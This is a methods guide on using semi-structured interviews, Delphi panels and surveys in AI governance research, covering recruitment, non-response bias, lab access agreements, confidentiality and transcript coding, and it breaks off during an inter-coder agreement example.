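# Expert interviews and Delphi panels in AI governance research

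## What the two methods are and how to choose between them

Expert interviews and Delphi panels are two ways of gathering what specialists know and think. An interview is a conversation with one specialist. A Delphi panel is a group of specialists who answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymised answers between rounds. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how governments and companies can steer the development of AI, use these methods when documents and statistics are not enough.

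Researchers can learn only so much from documents in this field, partly because the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI companies, or labs) keep much of their work private. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, looked for public statements on how far labs reported safety incidents and whether they had emergency response plans, and found none. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, could count only public AI security projects, and they warn that their figures may be too low wherever industry and government work in private. Most proposed policies have also never been enforced by any government, so there is no data on what they cost or prevent. Researchers therefore ask people who know a lab from the inside, or who have run something similar elsewhere.

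### The semi-structured interview

A semi-structured interview follows a prepared list of topics but lets the interviewer change the order and ask follow-up questions. The reason to choose it is the follow-up questions. Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote the first published Delphi study, explains in *The Delphi Method* (2016) that an interviewer can probe the reasons behind a forecast, look for biases in it and pursue unexpected hints. If an engineer mentions in passing that managers set a release date before the safety tests had finished, an interviewer can ask who set the date and what would have happened if the model had failed. A questionnaire written in advance would not include those questions.

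The drawback of interviews is that the answers are harder to compare. Each participant has a slightly different conversation, so a count of how many people raised a point is less informative than the same count from a questionnaire. Someone who never mentioned antitrust law may have no worries about it, or may have spent the hour on other topics.

### The Delphi study

The Delphi method comes from RAND, an American research organisation that then worked largely on military questions. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that its purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". In an early trial, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360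 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360.

RAND's researchers wanted the judgment of a group without the habits of a meeting, where the loudest person may win and people hesitate to drop a position they have taken in front of colleagues. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, described the method by three features. Counting the rounds separately from the feedback gives four:

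- Anonymity: opinions go back to the group without names attached.
- Repeated rounds: each panellist answers the same questions at least twice.
- Controlled feedback: the organisers decide what the panel sees between rounds, usually a summary of the answers and sometimes the arguments for them.
- A statistical summary: the group's answer is a number, such as a median, and not a statement that everybody has signed.

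Gordon illustrates the procedure with the date of a first crewed landing on Mars. In round one each panellist names a date. In round two everyone sees the range, and those at the extremes reconsider and give their reasons. Someone who expects a late landing might argue that robots can do the work. The organisers condense such arguments and present them in round three, when panellists may revise their dates or rebut the arguments. Round four repeats the exercise with the rebuttals included. Because one extreme answer can shift a mean a long way, Gordon advises reporting the median, along with the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

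The spread of estimates usually shrinks. Dalkey found that most of the narrowing happens between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy improved over the rounds on questions where he could check it. But in *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), also at RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaire methods in its place. Gordon also cites a later critic, Fred Woudenberg, who argued that consensus comes from pressure on the people with extreme views. Gordon partly concedes this, because only the outliers have to write justifications, and a panellist with a weakly held opinion may switch to avoid writing one. Convergence alone is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. The bomb estimates narrowed from a hundredfold range to roughly a twofold one, but nobody can say whether the right number lay inside it.

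### The policy Delphi

Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 and reported on it in 1970. It is a Delphi study meant to bring out the range of positions and arguments on a policy rather than to reach consensus. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), Turoff argues that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". An analyst can estimate what one option would do, but the estimate will not settle which option a government ought to choose, because people weigh the effects differently.

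The organisers state the issue, list the options and collect first positions. They then draw out the reasons for disagreement, have the panel assess those reasons, and put the options to the panel again. The full process takes five rounds, but most organisers use three or four by drafting the obvious issues and options themselves. Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for confidence in its truth. Turoff allows "no judgment" as an answer but no neutral midpoint, because organisers learn very little from a neutral vote.

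He also noticed that people with strong views tend to assume the first opposing votes come from ignorance, which a few comments will correct. They realize that the other side thinks it has a case only when they see the third questionnaire, and then they start arguing carefully. Some panels begin in agreement and end in disagreement, which counts as a useful result in a policy Delphi. A version that stops after two rounds will probably miss much of this.

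### Matching the question to the method

| What the researcher wants to know | Method | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| How a lab does something, why, and what the researcher has not thought to ask | Semi-structured interviews | Accounts, reasons, new considerations |
| Which of many options matter most, or how large or likely something is | Delphi study | A ranking or an estimate, with its spread |
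| Where informed people disagree about a policy, and on what grounds | Policy Delphi | A map of positions and arguments |
| How many people in a group hold an opinion now | One-round survey | A quick count |

The most common mistake is probably putting a question to a panel just because one is available. Gordon warns that it is easy to use Delphi for questions that better techniques can answer. Researchers don't need a panel for a figure they can compute or look up, and a panel is a poor way to learn private facts. If twenty academics vote on how often labs postpone releases for safety reasons, the result is the median of twenty guesses. Interviews with two people who sat in the release meetings would be more useful.

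A Delphi panel is worth the effort when nobody knows the full answer but many people know part of it. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) discuss one such case in *Scalable Delphi*, a study by Murray and colleagues. Over two rounds, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed in developing malware with the help of language models of differing ability. Researchers cannot run that experiment on real attackers, and no single interviewee could answer the question.

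### A one-round survey and its limits

The best-known attempt to collect expert opinion on lab safety practices was a survey, not an interview study or a Delphi. In spring 2023 Schuett and colleagues, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sent a questionnaire to 92 experts from labs, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do on a five-point scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (2). AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, and the survey closed in under two weeks.

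Respondents agreed with nearly all the statements. On seven of them, including those on risk assessments before deployment, outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed. Respondents disagreed in 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings. Even the least popular statement, that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, had an average score above zero.

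Two evaluators assessed the paper for The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public evaluations of research. Both rated it highly but doubted how much the agreement meant. One pointed out that the statements measured agreement in principle without asking respondents to consider trade-offs, such as whether they would still support outside audits that significantly delayed product releases. The other noted that some statements came from what labs already did or planned to do, so lab staff may have been endorsing their own practices. The results are consistent with this suspicion but do not prove it. Lab staff averaged 1.54 across the statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

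Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this. They suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but defended it as a foundation for others to build concrete rules on. They also acknowledged that they had not asked for reasons, and that respondents could read "should" as meaning now, in five years or just before AGI. The lack of reasons mattered most where opinion was lukewarm. On notifying other labs, for example, they could only guess whether respondents found the idea undesirable or merely unworkable. Turoff's separate scales for desirability and feasibility are designed to distinguish between the two.

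Adding a second, Delphi-style round to the survey would have changed little by itself, because telling a panel that 98% of it favours risk assessments gives nobody a reason to reconsider. The statements also needed to include costs and dates. Conversation is a good source of those, as the GovAI team's follow-up workshop showed. 21 of the invited experts talked there under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They raised obstacles that an agreement scale would have missed, including antitrust trouble for labs that cooperate and the worry that a risk a lab has written down could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. The survey is now most useful as a record of what 51 people endorsed in the spring of 2023.

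### How much time there is

Many people who run such studies have one summer to do it. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, lasted twelve weeks, from 8 June to 28 August. Fellows spent the first two weeks exploring the field before they settled on a project, which left ten weeks to carry it out.

A three-round Delphi does not fit into a summer fellowship. Gordon estimates that one takes at least three to four months, including preparation and analysis, and that a single round can easily take three weeks. Cutting it to two rounds barely helps. Linstone and Turoff allow a month or more just to write the first questionnaire of a policy Delphi, and two three-week rounds take another six weeks, which leaves no time to analyse the answers. A fellow working alone can realistically finish a set of interviews or a one-round survey. A Delphi needs a longer post or a team that can continue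 into the autumn.

There are two ways to shorten a Delphi. In a Real-Time Delphi, which Gordon also describes, panellists fill in an online form, see the group's average and reasons straight away, and can change their answers at any time. This removes the wait between rounds, though the organisers must still recruit the panel and write good questions. The more radical option is to replace the panellists with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave models different expert personas and ran them through the Delphi procedure. The models' estimates agreed with those of human panels on most quantities in three earlier studies and diverged most where every panel was least certain. This approach could help with rehearsing a questionnaire or producing a first estimate of a risk. It doesn't help with questions about private practice, because the models have not attended the release meetings either.

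### Interviews first, ratings second

Researchers with enough time often combine the methods: interviews supply the items, and a panel then rates them. Gekker and colleagues, from the AI security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, worked this way to decide which AI security projects deserve attention first. They began with five semi-structured interviews of about an hour each, with people from government, industry and nonprofits. Two researchers reviewed the notes for recurring themes, which informed a list of 60 candidate projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, proposed additions and, once the researchers had merged duplicates, scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects. Seven other experts scored how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted the public efforts already under way. A formula combined the three:

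cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula adds 1 for the new project, on the assumption that all efforts towards a goal share its value equally. It changes the ranking considerably. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first on importance, at 46.89, but scored only 0.18 on cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security resources ranked first on cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, with an importance score of 8.75.

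Gekker and colleagues calculated those importance figures by converting the 1-to-5 scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of their scoring guide, and then averaging them. They acknowledge that this may amplify extreme ratings. One expert who moves from a 4 to a 5 adds 90 points to a project's total, or at least 6.4 points to its average across 14 people. Only 11.7 points separate the first project on the importance list from the tenth, so two experts who each raised their score for the tenth project from 4 to 5 could lift it to the top.

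The choice of items deserves as much scrutiny as the scores. The paper discloses that Irregular sells security testing to labs, that its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and that several of the resulting recommendations match its services.

The workshop was also not a Delphi, though it came close. The experts scored the projects independently and then discussed their reasons in small groups, but the paper reports no second round of scoring. Scores from a second round would have shown readers how many of the 5s remained after the discussion.

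## Recruiting lab staff, officials and other experts

Gekker and colleagues found the experts for their ranking of security projects largely through professional networks, so the ranking partly reflects whom they could reach. Most studies of AI governance share this problem, because there is no register of AI experts and lab staff have little reason to answer a stranger's email. Researchers can reduce the problem, though not eliminate it, and show readers how large it is by defining who counts as an expert, listing the people who fit, setting a target for each sector and viewpoint, inviting people through several channels, and recording the outcome of every invitation.

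### Deciding whom to invite

Who counts as an expert should depend on the research question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study on 24 kinds of AI risk. They admitted anyone with at least three substantive research contributions or at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at a lab, a think tank or a government AI agency. They applied these criteria through screening questions at the start of the survey. Such criteria are easy to apply and report, but they are broad: someone with two years at a think tank qualifies but may never have seen how a lab makes decisions. For a study of how labs decide to release models, a better criterion is whether the person has taken part in such a decision.

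A study draws its invitations from a sampling frame, a list of potential participants. To build theirs, Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added individuals who belonged to none of those organisations. This is purposive sampling, which means choosing participants for their knowledge or position rather than at random. They concede that the frame probably leaned towards experts they already knew, and suggest that later studies include junior people and specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Someone who ran incident reporting for an airline may be more useful than another AI researcher when the topic is a policy that no government has tried with AI.

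Officials are easier to list than most experts because their posts show what they work on. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a two-round policy Delphi on European AI governance. Their invitees included staff from the European Parliament and from the relevant units of the European Commission's digital department. Five policymakers answered in each round, about a quarter of the panel. Two people from industry answered in the first round and one in the second.

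A quota would have exposed that gap early. The researcher sets a minimum for each sector and keeps inviting people until enough accept. If the target is five people from companies and only two have agreed, the next invitations go to companies, even if eight more academics are willing to take part. The gap also affects how much the results show. In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, but at most one of them came from industry, so the survey provides little evidence of industry's views.

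Quotas by viewpoint are harder to set, since the researcher has to guess people's views before asking them. Published papers and employers are rough guides. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that do AI research. Most of the frontier lab staff saw a clear path to such systems, while the academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. If the sample had included fifteen lab researchers and two academics, the totals would have looked quite different, even if each group's views had been the same.

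### Whom each channel reaches

Field and colleagues recruited seven participants through a literature search, eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and participants' recommendations.

A literature search finds people with a public record, and anyone can repeat it. It misses officials, who mostly write memos rather than papers, and the many lab employees whose work never leaves the company. Workshops are better at finding people working on a subject now, including students without a reputation yet. But a researcher who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy will probably not submit a paper to a workshop on self-improving models, so workshop lists tend to leave out sceptics.

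People who know a researcher are more likely to reply to an interview request than strangers are. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe about privacy risks. They approached more than 150 suitable people on LinkedIn, exchanged emails with 45, and interviewed 17. They found the other eight through personal contacts and referrals. The drawback is that contacts tend to come from the researcher's own circle, where people often share the same opinions.

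Snowball sampling, or asking participants to suggest others, is often the quickest way into a lab because an introduction from a colleague helps a lot. It also over-represents the views of the first participants. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed generally said their coworkers held similar views to their own, so five people referred from one team may all give the same opinion. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for people who might see the matter differently, and any study that uses snowballing should do the same.

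Self-nomination, where anyone can apply through a public form, reaches people unknown to the researchers and their contacts. It also attracts those who care most about the subject. Saeri and colleagues, who used such a form, warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. Their entry test could exclude applicants who lacked experience, but not those committed to a cause.

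Researchers should record the channel through which they recruited each panellist. Saeri and colleagues could calculate a response rate only for people invited from their own database or by snowballing, 163 of whom completed the survey out of 826 invited. As many as 109 of the 272 panellists came through the public form or outreach in professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations. Even with four recruitment channels, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The panel covered 37 countries, but only about 57 members were from the rest of the world.

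### What non-response does to a percentage

| Study | Invited | Took part | Share | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues, interviews | 182 | 25 | 14% | 7 current and 4 former frontier lab staff, 9 academics, 5 others |
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi | 826 through two tracked channels | 163 through those channels, 272 in all | 20% (tracked channels) | 79% of the 272 from Europe or North America |
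| Ojanen and colleagues, policy Delphi | 203 | 29, of whom 12 in both rounds | 14% | Industry: 2 people, then 1 |
| Schuett and colleagues, survey | 92 | 51 | 55% | 25 from labs |
| Gekker and colleagues, scoping interviews | 30 | 5 | 17% | 2 officials, 2 from nonprofits, 1 from industry |
| Klymenko and colleagues, LinkedIn interviews | over 150 | 17 | about 11% | AI developers in Europe |

The survey by Schuett and colleagues stands out, partly because of its design. The questionnaire was short, which made it a much smaller request than an hour-long interview. The team also knew many of the invitees and sent reminders up to the last three days.

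Low response rates can cause non-response bias, which occurs when people who decline would have answered differently from those who take part. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom (80%) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The share of all invitees who hold this view could be anywhere from 11% (20 of 182), if none of the 157 who did not take part shares it, to 97% (177 of 182), if all of them do.

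The gap between the two extremes always equals the share of invitees who did not take part, here 86 percentage points. The true figure is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but a fairly mild assumption is enough to turn the reported large majority into a minority. If the people who did not take part hold the view half as often as those who did, the share among all 182 invitees falls to about 45%.

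The main result of Schuett and colleagues was that 50 of their 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment. Even if all 41 experts who did not respond had disagreed, a majority of 50 out of 92, or 54%, would still be in favour. This majority applies only to the people on their list, which the team had drawn up themselves.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty a little by recording whether each invited person refused, and for what reason, never replied, or agreed but never found a date. Field and colleagues give one total for everybody who did not take part, so readers cannot tell how many refused and how many never replied. The distinction matters because refusals that mention an employer's rules are evidence about the employer, whereas unanswered emails may only have been caught by spam filters. Researchers can also compare people who answered the first email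 with those who answered only after a reminder, since late answers are a rough guide to the missing ones.

### The reply that interviews are not polls

Interviewers usually respond to these sums by saying that they want the range of reasons people give, not the share of people who give them. Field and colleagues say the same and disclaim any finding about consensus among AI researchers. The reply is right within limits, because an argument is no weaker for coming from one person. One engineer might explain, for instance, that a lab could keep its best model for internal use because its computing power earns more there than in serving customers.

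The reply doesn't hold when researchers draw conclusions from their counts. Field and colleagues put "20 of the 25 researchers" in their abstract, a figure readers are likely to repeat. They also compare how common certain views are among lab staff and academics, based on groups of seven and nine people.

It also fails when the people who decline have reasons that nobody else has. Employees with strict non-disclosure agreements may know about problems that colleagues who agree to talk have never seen. Sceptics may turn down an interview about an "intelligence explosion" because they find the idea silly, and the study then lacks their explanation of why. More interviews of the same kind will not fill the gap. Klymenko and colleagues followed a common rule and stopped once their analysis turned up no new themes. A researcher can learn from this rule that people willing to talk have run out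 of new things to say, but not what the unwilling would have added.

### Former employees

When current lab staff won't talk, researchers can interview former staff instead. Four of the eleven participants with frontier lab experience in the study by Field and colleagues were former staff. They no longer have a manager at the lab to worry about, although a non-disclosure agreement may still bind them. They may be the best source available for questions about the past, such as how a lab came to release a particular model in 2024.

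Former lab staff's knowledge goes out of date quickly, though. One former lab researcher attributed lab staff's confidence to having seen first-hand how fast things had moved, but people lose that view when they leave. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, recently measured progress at the AI company Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark scores imply that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in the last year. Someone who left a year ago missed all of it and can't know what the unreleased models do, how much of the research AI now carries out, or whether the safety procedures they remember still exist.

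People's reasons for leaving a lab may also be related to their views. The former lab staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on whether the path to automated AI research was clear, while most current staff thought it was. Doubters may be more likely to leave, or current staff may have seen newer evidence, but four people are too few to tell. Researchers who interview former employees should record when they left and what they worked on, ask only about the period they were there, and report their answers separately from those of current staff.

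### Access as a bargain

An outside interviewer decides what to publish but can check very little of what staff say. If the company gives a researcher access, the researcher can compare the interviews with internal data, but the company will usually want something in return.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of such a bargain. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October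 2025.

In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it used that right. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

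Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026) had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgment. Her objection applies with some force here, because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who might have interpreted it differently cannot see it.

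Even so, the access revealed a detail that outside interviewers would almost certainly have missed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI brought to its research as large but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall figure was above two. An employee talking to an outsider would most likely have repeated the public description. METR was also free to disagree in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning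 threshold.

The need to keep a lab's goodwill can shape findings even without censorship. A researcher who hopes to be let in again next year may drop a hostile question or pick the milder of two fair wordings. Anthropic sensibly wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, but they would still depend on that company for future access.

Researchers who never enter a lab can also have ties to the field they study. Three of the six members of Klymenko's team, which studied the privacy risks of AI, worked at Google. Field and colleagues found some of their participants through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which also funded the study. People who meet through a programme on AI alignment are probably more worried about AI than most researchers are, and the study's main finding is that most participants were worried. The finding may still be right, but this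 is a good reason to ask whether participants found through the literature search answered differently from those recruited through contacts.

If interviewers had a legal right to question staff, they would depend much less on goodwill. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list personnel interviews among six ways states could check that others are keeping to an agreement. They consider this approach relatively simple but note that its effectiveness depends on how well people who help to hide a violation can lie.

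No academic has such a right, so the terms have to go into a written agreement before the first interview. The agreement should settle what the company may delete, whether the researcher may disclose the deletions, what happens to the material if the company withdraws partway through, and who picks the interviewees. If managers pick them, the researcher can recruit a few more employees independently and compare what the two groups say.

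## Interviewing under confidentiality and analysing the answers

Lab employees who talk to a researcher could lose their jobs or be sued, while the lab itself usually risks little more than embarrassment. Researchers therefore have to decide before the first interview how they will describe participants and who else could access the recordings. Those decisions also limit how far readers can check the results.

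### One study, from question guide to findings

The interviews by Field and colleagues on automating AI research are a good worked example because their paper reproduces the question guide, the consent script and a prompt used in the analysis. They held 25 interviews in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The guide has 14 core questions in three parts: how participants expect AI to speed up AI research, what labs would do with such systems, and the risks and possible rules. The rules include "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

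When a key term first came up, the interviewer gave a fixed definition. An "intelligence explosion", for example, meant AI building better AI at a growing pace until the process no longer needs people. Without that definition, two participants might both say yes, one meaning fast progress and the other meaning machines running the whole process, and the researcher would count them as agreeing.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Interviewers asked participants whether automated AI research would create risks or amplify other risks. That it would amplify other risks was the most common concern, appearing in 18 transcripts. Participants may well believe this, but an open question would probably have produced a lower count. It is safer to ask an open question first, prompt afterwards, and record which answers came before the prompt.

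The most useful results are the reasons participants gave. In 12 transcripts, participants argued that labs would keep their best research models private to avoid helping competitors, while in 10 they argued that labs would have to release them to earn revenue and satisfy investors. Participants were split on red lines. A forecaster pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent.

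A 2024 study of how developers should report dangerous AI capabilities to the US government began with a seven-person workshop. The researchers then switched to individual interviews, which made it easier to reach busy officials and industry staff, and spoke to 66 experts in all. Individual interviews also protect participants better because nobody else hears their answers. However, the researchers revised their proposal along the way, so early and late participants reacted to different drafts.

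Baker and colleagues published a lightly condensed version of the guide for their 18 interviews on verifying AI agreements. They asked generalists whether the proposed framework had gaps and asked specialists narrower questions, such as how precisely physical measurements could show how heavily an AI chip is being used. Readers of the guide can see that interviewees were asked different questions, so a count across all 18 interviews would mean little.

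### Getting past the official line

All the current lab staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed said their labs regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One was impressed that leaders raised worries about this themselves. These accounts may be true, but they are also what a press office would like employees to say. The best follow-up is to ask when the interviewee's team last discussed the subject, who brought it up, and what changed afterwards. Someone repeating a general impression will find such specific questions hard to answer.

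For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts about industry influence on AI regulation. The researchers asked for examples whenever an interviewee said that companies used a particular tactic, and they also looked at press reports and other public material. Other witnesses can also help corroborate a claim if they are independent. The accounts of three engineers who heard the same speech at a staff meeting are good evidence of what the chief executive said, but not of whether it was true.

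It also helps to ask participants how they know something. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian infrastructure operators about staff using AI tools without approval. Only one organisation reported no such use, which it credited to blocking the tools early. A manager who knows that the company blocked a website can't easily know what employees do on their own phones.

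Hindsight bias is harder to detect because the participant may be sincere. People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside labs remember the old arguments against rapid progress and how they turned out to be false. They may have forgotten the objections that proved right. An interviewer can ask what the participant expected before the outcome was known, and whether they wrote it down. If the document is confidential, the participant can check it privately and report only its date and what they had predicted.

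### Deciding how to describe participants

| Level of attribution | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|
| Named | The person's name, post and words |
| Role only | Their words, with an agreed description such as "a safety researcher at a frontier AI company" |
| Chatham House Rule | What they said, but not who they are or whom they work for |
| Background only | Nothing from the interview itself, though the researcher may use it to look for other sources |

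The consent form should spell out the chosen level, because people use these labels differently. Many journalists, for instance, take "on background" to mean that they may quote someone without naming them.

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) held 14 expert interviews under the Chatham House Rule and published only their interviewees' fields. Wei and colleagues described interviewees by role and asked them to agree to the exact wording. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) let 33 content moderation professionals choose how identifiable to be. Only one of the 16 who chose to be identified worked for a major technology company at the time, compared with 11 of the 17 who stayed anonymous. A study that quotes only named people will probably draw mostly on academics and former staff.

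Field and colleagues read their consent script aloud and asked participants to say "I confirm". Participants could skip questions, spoke for themselves, not their employers, and had 48 hours to withdraw or change answers before the researchers anonymised the transcript. They could also review their quotes before publication. Quote review catches errors and revealing details, but it also lets participants soften what they said. Researchers can limit this by agreeing in advance that participants may correct facts and remove identifying details, but not rewrite opinions.

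### How a participant table can identify someone

Re-identification means working out who an unnamed participant is from details in the published text. Suppose Lab A has 1,000 employees, of whom 40 work on model evaluations and 15 are directors. Describing a participant only as a director, or only as someone who works on evaluations, wouldn't identify them, but giving both details could, because only one person may fit both. The participants and numbers below are invented.

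| Participant | Detailed description | People who fit | Broader description | People who fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Lab A, model evaluations, director | 1 | Frontier AI company, technical staff | 4,000 |
| P2 | Lab A, security, engineer | 25 | Frontier AI company, technical staff | 4,000 |
| P3 | Lab B, public policy, team lead | 2 | Frontier AI company, other staff | 1,500 |
| P4 | National AI agency, testing, deputy head | 1 | Government official | 300 |

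The broader descriptions protect P1 and P4, but readers can no longer tell whether either was senior enough to be well informed. The researcher can restore some of that information for the group, for example by reporting that all the lab participants had attended at least one release meeting.

A carefully anonymised participant table does not help if identifying details appear elsewhere in the paper. Field and colleagues list one participant only as a PhD student, but name the student's university beside a quote in the appendix. They also number their participants, so a reader can collect everything one person said and combine the clues. One entry in Blackwell's table of anonymised participants lists four jobs and the employers. The participants wrote these descriptions themselves, but people don't always realise how unusual their career is. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues avoided the problem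 by publishing only totals for the whole group. A good final check is to ask someone who knows the field to read the draft and guess who the participants are.

### Employment contracts and whistleblower law

A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even over facts already public. OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms or risk losing equity they had already earned, until press reports in May 2024 led it to drop the practice. Anonymity makes a breach of either agreement harder to discover but doesn't make it legal. Interviewers should ask participants at the start not to reveal confidential information. They should also ask whether any agreement limits what participants can say, since a contract may be the reason a former employee offers no criticism.

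California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, stops developers from punishing or gagging certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also protects reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act on them, so it does not cover what an employee tells an academic in an interview.

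### When a court wants the records

Researchers cannot guarantee complete secrecy. From 2001 to 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded about 50 interviews with former members of armed groups in the Northern Ireland conflict, and promised to keep the recordings secret until the interviewees died. According to the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the project used codes instead of names, and only the librarian and the project's director were to have access to the key. British authorities investigating a 1972 killing nevertheless asked the US government to obtain the tapes.

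In 2012 the court rejected the researchers' attempt to block the subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. The college's contract with the director had limited confidentiality to what American law allows, but the agreements interviewees signed did not mention this limit. The judges called the situation "clearly avoidable", Inside Higher Ed reported. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, most US states have laws that shield reporters from such demands, but these laws generally don't cover academics and don't apply in federal court.

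Private companies can demand records too. In 2025 OpenAI, then in a legal fight with Elon Musk, subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. It wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of them, the Midas Project, said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees. A researcher who keeps records of interviews with former OpenAI staff could receive a similar demand.

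An honest consent form states that the researcher will protect participants' identities as far as the law allows, and that a court could order the release of any records that still exist. The script that Field and colleagues read out does not include this warning. In it, they do promise the most effective protection, which is to delete recordings after transcription and anonymised transcripts when the research ends. Researchers need to set the deletion schedule in advance, because destroying records after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

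Deletion protects participants only if no copies remain elsewhere. Field and colleagues recorded their interviews on Google Meet, and some participants worked at Google DeepMind. They transcribed some interviews with Otter.ai, an online service, and sent anonymised transcripts to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, where other participants worked. Nothing suggests that anyone at these companies looked at the material, but a nervous participant would want to know that their services handled it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues used professional transcribers and removed names afterwards, so the transcribers heard the names. A researcher can avoid both problems by using Whisper, a free speech recognition model that runs on an ordinary computer.

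### What readers lose

Readers cannot check an anonymous claim. If "a frontier lab employee" says managers ignored a failed safety test, nobody outside the study can ask the managers for their side or find out whether the employee was there. Researchers can help readers judge the claim by stating whether the participant saw the event or heard about it, how many independent people confirmed it, and whether any document supports it.

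Deleting transcripts makes the problem worse, because nobody can count the answers again later. Researchers can partly solve this by keeping and publishing a grid that shows which participants expressed which views, without quotes or job details. They should still check that no combination of views identifies a participant.

### Coding the transcripts

Coding means labelling passages by theme or position so that the researcher can compare and count them. In the study by Field and colleagues, the first author developed the themes alone after reading the transcripts. The team used Claude to sort participants into positions for the charts. Claude received each transcript in a separate session, with instructions to extract quotes and choose a category, such as "expects internal deployment" or "no clear position".

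The published prompt includes the type of organisation the participant works for, which is an avoidable weakness. The study compares lab staff with academics, and a model may read an ambiguous answer differently if the prompt labels the speaker as a lab employee. The researchers could have removed the label, or swapped the labels in a second run to see whether the model assigned different categories. A person should also code a sample without seeing the model's choices.

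With two coders, researchers can measure how often they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two coders read 25 transcripts and record whether each participant supports red lines:

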